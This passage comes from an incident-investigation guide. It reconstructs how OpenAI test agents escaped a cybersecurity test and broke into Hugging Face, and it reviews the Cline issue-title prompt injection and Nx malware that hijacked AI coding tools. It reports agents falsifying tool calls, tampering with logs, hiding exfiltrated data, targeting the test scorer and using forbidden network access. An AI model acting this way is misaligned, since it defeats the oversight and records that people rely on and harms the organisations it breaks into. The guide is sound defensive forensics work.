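| Each tool's version, functions and instructions | What the agent could do with the tool | Circumstances |
| Access requirements and stored user data | Whether the agent needed a password, and what the tool already knew about the user | Circumstances |
| Tool state and errors | What changed during the run, such as the contents of a shopping cart | Circumstances |

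If the flight-booking agent logged in as another customer, an investigator with only the list of actions could not tell why. The user's prompt would show whether the traveller had asked for this, and the tool records would show whether the airline's site had left the other customer's password filled in. The agent's reasoning might show that it mistook the account for the traveller's own.

Ezell and colleagues don't expect companies to publish all of this. They recommend that an incident report include the exact model and system version, basic facts about each tool, and redacted logs. Developers should keep the complete logs and share them with investigators on request. Some of the tool information is on public web pages that may change, so a report should link to archived copies from the time of the incident.

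How long a company keeps its logs can determine whether a breach can be investigated. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. It stored nothing for some approved customers who had agreements to that effect. Anthropic's own test incidents began in April 2026, and it disclosed them at the end of July. A customer who discovered a breach after a similar gap could find that the supplier had already deleted the transcript. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can make purchases or handle other risky tasks, even if nobody has reported a problem.

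The paper's table covers information that developers, deployers and users hold. It has no row for network logs from the company that runs the agent or logs from the organisation the agent broke into. Those logs are the main way to check whether a transcript is accurate, and a victim may have no other records.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

OpenAI held the transcripts, so Hugging Face had to begin its investigation without them. Its best evidence came from a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. The agents had taken over this sandbox and run the intrusion from it. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while forcing the agents out.

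Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) describes how the company did this work. According to the summary that Schneier reproduced, staff first matched the recovered log entries to individual commands and to answers the agents had submitted to their test. They then compared these actions with Hugging Face's own logs, including those from the machines that process datasets. The agents had split up and encrypted much of the code and data they sent, and staff used an AI model to decipher most of it. Hugging Face's interactive replay of the same name puts the total at 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters.

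The comparison with Hugging Face's own logs was essential because the agents had administrator control of the sandbox and could have changed or deleted the logs there. Hugging Face's logs were a separate record, but they were also at some risk because the agents gained full control of at least one of its production machines. An organisation can protect against such tampering by sending a copy of each machine's logs to another system as the machine produces them.

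The total is best read as a minimum. Hugging Face's first notice described more than 17,000 events as the full log of the attacker's actions, but the later summary describes them only as the actions staff were able to recover. Some of the agents' activity also took other routes. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that used Artifactory as a relay to download a private file from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days,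 and advised other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

METR ran into similar filters while working at OpenAI's offices, even though OpenAI had invited it in. OpenAI solved the problem by giving METR access to a model without the filters. A company that only pays for access to another company's model can't count on the same help during a breach.

Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were mainly interested in how the test's automated scorer worked. It analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when joining peaked, and classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These percentages are rough because METR had not checked the classifications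 carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. Even so, Hugging Face was right to present its explanation as an inference.

Outsiders later found further evidence on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, used only public information and came with a downloadable dataset. It reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work. Public traces are valuable because neither the developer nor the victim controls them, but that also means either company may lose them if it doesn't copy them early.

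### Estimating how much is missing

Unlike Hugging Face, METR had a great deal of material from inside OpenAI, but it had no simple way to tell whether the material was complete. Its copy of the message board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit on the board. METR sorted these entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. It also had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning.

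The first 285 or so transcripts OpenAI supplied came from a search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To test this set, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the runs that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to a run. OpenAI traced six of the fifteen with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

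OpenAI's next search used a simpler rule, selecting every test run by the two models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board, whether or not the run showed signs of an intrusion. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The broader rule was better because a search for known signs of an attack tends to miss the parts that investigators don't yet know about.

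METR drew another 100 messages to test the enlarged set. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the probable author of six more, and could not trace the last one. The rows of its results table add up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice. METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that its transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

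A sample of 100 can support claims like these, but only within limits. Let *m* be the share of all messages whose authors are missing from the set. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains no more than one such message is

(1 − *m*)^100 + 100*m*(1 − *m*)^99.

This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.7%, so the sample supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the set covers at least about 95% of messages. METR's "well over 95%" is a fair best estimate but goes slightly beyond what these 100 messages alone can establish. The same calculation for the 93 exact matches gives a lower limit of about 87%.

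Even a perfect score would have left some doubt. If 3% of the 63,000 messages, or nearly 1,900, had missing authors, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. Rare events are even easier to miss. If 50 of the messages (an invented number) described an attack on a second company, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 92% of the time. Sampling can therefore show that a set is nearly complete overall, but not that nothing important is missing.

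Much smaller samples can reveal a serious gap. METR's first test used fifteen messages, which were too few to measure coverage precisely but enough to show that the first set was far from complete.

Because the sample comes from posts on the board, the test also misses agents that read the board without posting and messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. METR thought this plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

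The messages without an exact match helped to explain what was missing from the transcripts. Three were posted after their author's transcript ended, one of them about three and a half hours later, which suggested that some transcripts stopped too early. Two others came from an agent whose computing environment had reset. The reset deleted the latest part of the agent's transcript and memory but left its messages on the board. The agent later wrote in its reasoning about seeing messages it did not remember sending. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had erased about 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

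### Missing times

METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but none for individual actions, and OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct them in the time available. METR estimated them by finding steps where an agent ran a command that displayed the time or received a web page that included it, then spacing the steps in between evenly.

To test this method, METR hid known times and estimated them from the known times on either side. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test was easier than estimating times in stretches with few known times. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

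Timing errors of this size rarely matter for a general account of several days, but they can reverse the order of two events. One apparent case of tampering seemed to have happened before the message board existed. METR thought that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was wrong, or it was not tampering. A harness that records the time of every tool call from a clock the agent can't change would make it unnecessary to estimate times. Without one, a report should mark its times as estimates and give the likely error.

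### Checking transcripts against independent logs

At least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. In some of these, the transcript recorded one command while the computer had run another. The true figure is probably higher, since METR's automated search missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification, and METR discovered it only on its third visit to OpenAI.

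METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. OpenAI also found that models had tried to tamper with their records, but concluded that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be right if the graders and monitors use logs other than the transcripts METR received. OpenAI does not identify the logs in its report. When a company says that its logs are intact, it should name them, explain why the agent could not change them and describe how staff checked.

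Any action important to a report's conclusions should have a match in a log that the agent could not write to. In the travel agent example, the transcript might show only a fare search at 14:02, while the airline's log shows a login to another customer's account from the same address at the same time. Investigators would then look for a missing or falsified part of the transcript. A transcript can also contain a login that is missing from the airline's log. The request may have failed, the airline's log may be incomplete, or the agent may have invented the result.

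A log counts as independent only if it was out of the agent's reach at the time. OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and later of a machine that ran Artifactory, so logs stored only on those machines could not settle a dispute about what the agents had done. A report should state where each log it relies on was stored and who or what could change it.

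The link between OpenAI and Hugging Face is a good example of this kind of check. Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the outside account the agents had used for storage. The two companies had gathered this evidence separately. Their records also agree about when the activity was heaviest, since Hugging Face's count of actions and METR's count of messages on the board both peaked on 11 July.

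Reasoning is harder to check because no outside system records it. Investigators can compare it with what the agent did next, but a transcript that matches every external log may still give a misleading account of why the agent acted.

### Using AI agents to read the evidence

METR used AI to read the transcripts because it judged that a similar investigation would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often with further agents working under them, and spent about $400,000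 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

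Errors of judgement can be harder to notice than missing data. One agent in the attack proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI to review the case, and it suggested that the first AI might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the summaries may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

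Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis added another risk, because it had also taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. Investigators can reduce this risk by giving their most important questions to a second model from another developer and reading the passages where the two disagree.

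METR's disclosure is a useful model for other reports. METR named the AI it used, described the known errors and explained the direction in which they might have biased the findings. It also listed twelve searches it had run across the full set of transcripts, and said that for three of them it had not had time to read and use much of the analysis.

The results also show why a report should describe each search in some detail, since a reader who saw only one number could easily get the wrong impression. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human found ten examples, but only three to six were real. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under a looser one.

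A report that relies on AI to read its evidence should therefore state:

- which model and version did the reading, and whether the same model was involved in the incident;
- what investigators asked it to find, and what counted as a match;
- how many results a person checked, how that person chose them, and how many were wrong;
- which findings nobody checked against the original transcripts.

Checking a random sample of results is the most informative, because it estimates the error rate. For example, if a person checks 100 randomly chosen results and finds four mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 10%. Checking only the most striking examples makes those examples more reliable but reveals little about the rest. Investigators also need to check some transcripts in which the AI found nothing, because reviewing its matches can't uncover the cases it missed.

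## Building the timeline

With the records saved and checked, investigators can put the events in order. A simple list of times may be enough for one human intruder. An incident with agents can involve thousands of actions by hundreds of runs, and in a single list it is easy to miss the few moments when a person noticed a problem or made a decision. The following method keeps those moments visible:

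1. Convert every time to UTC. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, which was still the evening of 10 July at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. For decisions by staff, note the local time and the day of the week as well.
2. Give each entry a source and a level of confidence, such as "two records agree", "one record", "estimate" or "disputed".
3. Use separate columns for agents' actions, alerts, decisions by staff, and notices to other organisations.
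4. Combine rapid actions into groups, each with a start time, an end time and a count. Start a new group whenever an alert or a decision occurs, so that readers can see what the agents did before and after it.
5. If several agents played distinct parts, show their activity side by side on the same time scale.

The full timeline may have thousands of rows, so it works best as a spreadsheet. The security firm HiddenLayer published one for the Hugging Face intrusion, though it covers only one day. The incident report needs only the entries that its conclusions depend on.

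### From the first file to the public announcement

The table below applies this method to the OpenAI and Hugging Face case. Most entries come from OpenAI's technical report, which has a narrative and, at the end, a table of key technical events. The last column shows whether each of these entries comes from the narrative or that table. Details from Hugging Face's side come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze of the timeline that Hugging Face released on 27 July.

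| Time (UTC) | Agents | Alerts and observations | Decisions by staff | Notices | Source and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 20 April, 07:59 | Write the first known file to Artifactory | | | | Table; one record |
| Tue 12 May, 17:06 | Post the first message on the board | | | | Table; one record |
| Tue 26 May, 18:24 | Reach the internet through Artifactory | | | | Table; one record |
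| About 26 May | | A team sees an agent using the board and forbidden internet access | Unknown | | Narrative; approximate |
| Fri 26 June, 20:15 | Gain administrator rights over Artifactory | | | | Table; METR read the transcript |
| Sat 27 June | Scan the internal network | A monitoring tool flags the scan | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | | Narrative; date only |
| Sat 4 July, late | Overload Artifactory, which goes down | | | | Both; approximate |
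| Sun 5 July, 19:50 | | A monitoring alert leads responders to the compromise | Responders open a security incident | | Both; one record |
| Mon 6 July, 01:16 | | | Staff bring a rebuilt Artifactory online | OpenAI tells Artifactory's developer about the flaw | Table; notice from narrative, date only |
| Tue 7 July | | | Cybersecurity tests resume | | Narrative; date only |
| Wed 8 July, 00:06 | Reach the internet again | | | | Table; one record |
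| Thu 9 July, 04:01 or 08:30 | Run code on the outside sandbox | | | | noze and table; disputed |
| Fri 10 July, 09:41 | Find Hugging Face users' credentials | | | | Table; METR agrees |
| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | Obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server | | | | Table; METR agrees |
| Sat 11 July, 16:07 | Run their first command on a Hugging Face server | | | | Table; METR agrees |
| During the intrusion | | Hugging Face's security tools raise alerts that nobody connects | | | noze; no times |
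| Mon 13 July, 14:14 | Take the last action that Hugging Face recovered | | Hugging Face has already cut network access | | noze; one record |
| Thu 16 July | | | | Hugging Face announces the breach | Narrative; public |
| Fri 17 July | | | | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data | Narrative; date only |
| Sun 19 July, 12:03 | | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity linked to Artifactory | | | Table; one record |
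| Sun 19 July, 17:37 | | | Responders begin stopping the runs | | Table; one record |
| Mon 20 July | | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and they connect the two incidents | Narrative; date only |
| Tue 21 July | | | | OpenAI announces its part | Narrative; public |

METR estimated its times from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, so its agreement with OpenAI helps confirm that OpenAI read its records correctly, but not that the records themselves are reliable.

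### Three warnings before the intrusion

The late-May observation is the least documented of the early warnings. OpenAI does not report which team saw the activity, whom it told or what anyone decided. Gaps like these, whether left blank or marked "unknown" in the timeline, are a reason to interview the people involved.

On 27 June, the responders traced an agent's network scan to a cybersecurity test and learned that agents in the test were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The agents had gained administrator rights the day before. On 29 June, they first ran their own plugin in Artifactory, which gave them lasting control of the service. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented this, although agents in other runs could still have found the message board.

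The test was supposed to measure hacking, so a network scan may have looked like ordinary behaviour to the on-call staff. Nobody had yet seen agents break into another company. A timeline helps readers judge the staff's decision fairly if it states what they knew at the time. OpenAI does not report whether the staff knew about the administrator rights, which is an important omission.

The third warning was the outage. By the end of 5 July, responders had found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover, and OpenAI replaced Artifactory. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the information had not reached the people deciding whether it was safe to continue.

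Tests resumed on 7 July. METR gives both 7 and 8 July for the launch of the new runs, but the earliest transcript in its set starts at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, which supports the earlier date. Agents reached the internet again about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

By the dates OpenAI gives, the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. This could be a coincidence, and neither company has said that weekend staffing affected its response. But it is still worth asking who was on duty and whether they could reach someone with the authority to stop the tests.

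### What OpenAI's own table leaves out

OpenAI's narrative includes the 27 June alert and the decision to let the run continue, but its table of key technical events omits both. The table also omits the late-May observation and the 7 July restart. Someone who read only the table would see agents gain administrator rights on 26 June and responders open an incident on 5 July, and could easily conclude that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything in between.

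The table omits the two staff decisions that allowed the agents to carry on. Its title limits it to technical events, which might explain the omissions, but it includes several staff decisions that helped, such as rebuilding Artifactory and stopping the runs on 19 July. OpenAI disclosed both omitted decisions elsewhere, so this is a fault in the table rather than concealment, but journalists and other investigators are likely to copy the table without the surrounding text.

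The narrative also has gaps. It begins on 8 May, while the table starts with a file that agents wrote on 20 April. Drawing both from the same master timeline would prevent most of these mismatches.

A timeline entry labelled "first" should also specify what it was the first of and which records the investigators searched. OpenAI's table lists the first use of Artifactory to reach arbitrary outside addresses on 26 May, then lists what appears to be the same milestone on 4 June. The two events may differ technically, but the table does not include an explanation.

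Timelines also change as an investigation continues. A blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), sets out the events that OpenAI described at the Black Hat security conference in early August. It starts in May rather than April and puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, where the later technical report has 17 July. It has no entry for 27 June. Unlike the technical report, it dates the start of two training runs, giving 7 May for an experimental model and 11 June for the "highly persistent" one. Each published version of a timeline should have a date and a short list of what changed, so that readers can tell which differences are corrections.

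### Grouping actions and separating agents

Hugging Face sorted the agents' actions into groups that average fewer than three actions each. This detail is useful to a security team but far too fine for a report. noze gives daily totals: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. On the busiest day, agents averaged more than five actions a minute, so times to the nearest minute often don't show which action came first.

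The number of actions is a poor measure of their importance. On 10 July, a day with few actions, an agent found the credentials that the group used to start its attack. A summary should therefore combine counts with individual entries for the events that changed what the agents could do.

METR counted messages by the hour and drew one line for each agent, with colours marking when the agent found the board, first wrote on it and joined the attack. The next table shows three of these agents under the names they chose for themselves, with times estimated by METR.

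| Time (UTC) | PHASEONE10841 | 38148c | JAN183411 | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | Posts the first message on the main board | | | Dozens join within hours |
| 9 July, 08:00 | Finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks the board about it | | | Some look for credentials |
| 10 July, 09:40 | | Finds working credentials and shares them | | Some request access to private datasets |
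| 11 July, 04:40 | | Obtains internal data from a Hugging Face server | | One repeats the method and shares it |
| 11 July, 06:00 to 12:00 | | | | Hundreds switch to the attack |
| 11 July, 16:00 | | | Runs a command on a Hugging Face server, then helps coordinate the attack | Spread to more of Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July, 01:30 | | | Stops | Many stop at the same moment |

One agent suggested looking at Hugging Face, another was the first to get data out, and a third was the first to run a command there. Listing every action as the work of "the agent" would hide this, as well as how the agents passed discoveries to each other through the board.

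Without the last row, a reader could credit Hugging Face's response with the whole decline in activity at the end of the attack. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, but activity on the board had already fallen sharply because so many runs had ended on the 12th. METR does not know why those runs ended. It suspects that an outside process stopped them, because the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline.

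### How long did it take?

Reports often summarise an incident in a few intervals, such as how long an intruder spent inside or how long the organisation took to notice. These intervals depend heavily on which events the writer chooses as the start and end.

The agents were inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours, counting from the first disclosure of internal data at 04:38 on 11 July to the last recovered action at 14:14 on 13 July. Counting from when they first ran a command there, at 16:07 on 11 July, gives about 46 hours. The longer figure suits a customer who wants to know how long data was at risk, because the agents had production credentials before they ran any commands there, while the shorter one suits an engineer asking how long they could control Hugging Face's machines. Both figures may be slightly too long, since the last recovered action came after Hugging Face had cut network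 access.

The 58 hours fit Hugging Face's own figure of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", quoted on a discussion forum in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026). In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale (2026) described a campaign of four and a half days, counting from the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July. Both figures are accurate but easy to confuse. The Decoder reported that the agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, but that count covers the full four and a half days. About 4,900 of those actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained any internal data.

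The choice of start makes an even larger difference to the time OpenAI took to realise that its agents were responsible, which it did on 20 July:

| Starting event | Time until 20 July |
|---|---|
| First file that agents wrote to Artifactory, 20 April | 91 days |
| A team's observation, about 26 May | About 55 days |
| Alert about the network scan, 27 June | 23 days |
| Security incident after the outage, 5 July | 15 days |
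| First disclosure of Hugging Face's data, 11 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | 4 days |
| Alert that led to the discovery, 19 July | 1 day |

The intervals of one day and 91 days are both accurate, so a company could quote the shorter to look quick and a critic could quote the longer. Neither is a good measure of how well OpenAI detected the problem, because no agent had attacked Hugging Face's servers in April and the attack was over by 19 July. The 23 days since the June alert are the most relevant to OpenAI's handling of warnings, because by then responders had connected the suspicious activity to a particular test. For Hugging Face and its users, the nine days since the first disclosure matter more. The Decoder wrote in July that at least a week had passed since the first problematic behaviour. This was correct, but the earlier events that OpenAI later published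 showed that the interval was much longer.

Short intervals need the same care. On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, took control of a server and created a new administrator account. OpenAI connected the alert to the tests only later, and does not say when. If the report gave that time, readers could separate the hours staff spent working out what was happening from the hours they spent acting on it.

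### Comparing the two companies' timelines

OpenAI and Hugging Face each saw part of the same attack. Neither company's entries give the whole sequence of the agents' use of Hugging Face's private network (VPN), but the combined order makes sense. OpenAI's table lists agents extracting a VPN key at 20:18 on 11 July. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, lists a compromised server joining the network at 21:23. OpenAI then lists the outside sandbox joining at 22:59 the next evening.

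When two timelines disagree, investigators should first check whether the entries describe the same event. OpenAI dates the first write to the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the first message to about 23:00. METR also says the agent discovered it could create directories on the system seven hours before it used one to ask for help. OpenAI's entry is therefore probably the agent's first test of the method, and METR's is its first attempt to communicate. A combined timeline should list both as separate events.

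It is harder to settle when agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers managed together). Hugging Face puts it at 22:43 on 11 July. OpenAI writes that an agent read the necessary credential shortly before midnight and used it around midnight, but its table has no entry for the event. The difference could come from loose wording or from two agents using the same credential. Unless the companies can resolve it, a report should give the range.

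This also affects claims about speed. OpenAI states that agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, but Hugging Face's time implies it took under seven. OpenAI may be counting to a later step, early on 12 July, when agents showed that they could create new workloads in the clusters.

### The first code on the outside sandbox

The sources conflict most obviously on when agents gained control of the Modal sandbox they used to launch the attack. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands there with full control from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same time and adds that agents had set up a debugging shell, a way to keep entering commands, within an hour. OpenAI's table lists the first code execution at 08:30, the first confirmed full control at 11:34 and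 an interactive shell at 20:16. METR says only that this happened on the morning of 9 July.

A time-zone mistake is unlikely to explain the gap of four hours and 29 minutes. The gap is not a whole number of hours, so a simple conversion error would not produce it. The entries could still be two different commands with one clock four hours out, for example if someone had labelled New York time as UTC. But the same correction would move Hugging Face's time for administrator access from 22:43 to 02:43, well after OpenAI's "around midnight".

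The difference in the companies' evidence better explains the gap between their times. Hugging Face recovered logs from the sandbox itself, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the messages on their board, and some transcripts were missing parts of the agents' activity. OpenAI's time may be that of the earliest execution it could find. It may also belong to a different agent that repeated the break-in later, which would explain why OpenAI's later milestones are also hours behind Hugging Face's. OpenAI's own table somewhat supports the earlier time, because it shows that at 03:32 an agent shared full instructions for breaking into the sandbox.

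On this evidence, 04:01 is the better estimate of when agents first ran code on the outside sandbox, though it depends on logs from a machine the agents controlled. A report could say: "Agents were running commands on the outside sandbox by 04:01 UTC on 9 July, according to logs recovered from it. The earliest execution in OpenAI's published timeline was at 08:30." It would be wrong to average the times, or to choose one without mentioning the other.

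The companies could probably settle the question by searching OpenAI's transcripts for ZZROOTSTART, an unusual word that the first command in Hugging Face's timeline printed. If OpenAI found the word, it would know which run issued the command and could compare the times. If it didn't, the relevant transcript might be missing or incomplete, and the report should include that possibility.

Until then, the report should identify which conclusions depend on how the conflict is resolved. The 58 and 46 hours inside Hugging Face are the same either way, but the time between sharing the instructions and first using them could be 29 minutes or almost five hours. A writer who wants to show how quickly agents acted on one another's discoveries should resolve the conflict first or choose a different example.

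## Tracing outside instructions when an attacker used the agent

When an outsider hijacks an agent or runs it from the start, the timeline has to begin with the attacker's instruction, which may predate the harm by days. The report then has to connect the two. If the travel agent obeyed the planted line on the hotel's web page and forwarded the traveller's passport details, investigators would need to answer five questions:

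- Where did the instruction enter? It came through the hotel's page, so the report should also say who could edit that page.
- Which text did the agent read? The page may have changed since, so investigators need the version in the transcript.
- What authority did the agent hold? It could open the passport details and send email.
- Which action followed? The transcript should contain the tool call that sent the email, and the mail server's log should match it.
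- What did a person approve? The traveller may have agreed to "contact the hotel" without seeing what the agent had attached.

Finding a planted instruction and a leaked passport doesn't prove that the instruction caused the leak, since hotels often ask for passport details anyway. The link is much stronger if the agent emailed the details to an address that appears only in the planted text.

Cline and Nx, which both make tools for programmers, have published reports detailed enough to check against these questions.

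### Cline and the issue title

Cline makes an AI coding assistant, but the agent in this case was Claude, which Cline used to sort the bug reports and requests ("issues") that people post on its GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, Cline set up this automation on 21 December 2025. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude, which could run commands, would read it. An attacker could therefore put an instruction for Claude in an issue's title.

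Claude was formally allowed to read the code and write to issues, but not to change the code. However, the automation shared a store of temporary files with the process that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled Claude could tamper with files that the release process would later use, and that process held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. A list of the agent's formal permissions would not have shown this route, so a report should also list the systems the agent shared with more powerful processes.

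Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public 39 days later, on 9 February. It then removed the automation within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. They checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens, not even the exposed one.

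At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed openclaw, a legitimate but unrelated program, on users' computers. By 19:23 Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the token.

Cline attributes the incident to both the failed token replacement and the original design, which it calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It removed the AI automation and stopped its release processes from using the shared store. It replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular run of the release process. Staff now have to test that an old credential has stopped working. Cline audited every release since 21 December and found no other unauthorised versions.

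The post-mortem is candid about the staff's mistakes but weaker on the attack. Cline writes that an attacker "could" get from an issue title to the token, but doesn't identify the issue, the run in which Claude read it or the day somebody took the token. The best sign that anyone used this route is in the acknowledgements, where Cline credits Khan with finding indicators of compromise in the nightly release process. Clearly the weakness existed and somebody misused the token, but the steps in between are an inference, and Cline should have said so.

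Cline also uses "exposure window" for both the eight hours when the unauthorised version was available and the 58 days its audit covered. Users mainly need the first figure, but the second is a better guide to how long the credentials were at risk.

The formal advisory is OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Its title describes the release rather than the agent, so a researcher searching advisory titles for AI incidents could easily miss it.

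### Nx and the victims' own AI tools

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. In August 2025 its team added an automated check that printed the title of each proposed code change. If a title contained commands, the check ran them. This was an ordinary scripting fault that involved no AI. An attacker used it to start Nx's publishing process with altered code, which sent the attacker Nx's npm token. The attacker then used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx.

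When a programmer installed a malicious version, a script searched the computer for credentials and tried to use any AI coding tools it found, such as Claude or Gemini. It then posted the results publicly under the victim's GitHub account.

The table uses times from Nx's advisory, which CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer security centre, reproduces in full. The last column distinguishes when each event happened from when Nx learned of it.

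| Time (UTC) | Event | When and how Nx learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August, 20:31 | Nx adds the faulty check | 22 August, 19:17, from a post on X |
| 22 August, 19:45 | Nx removes the check from its main code | |
| 24 August, 20:50 | Attacker prepares code to send out the npm token | 27 August, 17:23, from a notification |
| 24 August, 21:04 | Attacker proposes a change with commands in its title | 27 August, from audit logs |
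| 26 August, 22:32 | Attacker publishes the first malicious versions | 27 August, 01:58, from an issue a user had opened at 00:30 |
| 27 August, 02:44 | npm removes most of the malicious versions | |
| 27 August, 10:20 | npm removes the last two packages | |
| 27 August, 18:50 | Nx reproduces the attack | |
| 27 August, 19:14 | Nx removes the check from its older branches | |

Nx's first repair failed because older branches, which are separate copies of the code, still contained the faulty check. The team believes the attacker submitted the proposed change to one of them. Cline's first repair failed similarly, as both companies checked the obvious place but the danger remained elsewhere. A report should therefore explain how staff tested each repair, including those made before the breach.

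Investigators have two outside instructions to trace here. The first is the title of the proposed change, which contained the commands. Someone has since deleted the proposed change, and Nx can no longer see it, so the advisory only illustrates what such a title might look like. The second is the prompt that the malware gave to the AI tools, which Nx could publish because it was inside the malicious package. The prompt was an instruction to list certain kinds of files without opening them unless necessary. It looks like a routine request on its own, so investigators would need the rest of the package to see that it was part of a theft.

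The tools ran on the victims' computers with whatever access the victims had given them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the malware started the tools with their permission checks switched off, so no person had to approve what they did. Some victims had not chosen to install Nx. When they opened a popular code editor, an extension automatically installed the latest version of Nx to check its version number.

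Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem, says only that the packages "attempted" to use AI tools. Neither Nx document reports how many computers a tool ran on, whether any tool refused, or what the tools found that the script would have missed. Nx did not have those records. StepSecurity, a security firm, described the attack as the first known case of its kind, but it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

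The two Nx documents also differ on two important points. Strumpflohner writes that the malicious packages were available for four hours before npm removed them completely. According to the times in the advisory, that is true of most of them, but two stayed up for almost twelve hours. Strumpflohner also writes that a missing digital signature led to the detection, while the advisory shows that a user reported the problem. The missing signature probably helped Nx work out that the packages had not come from its own release process.

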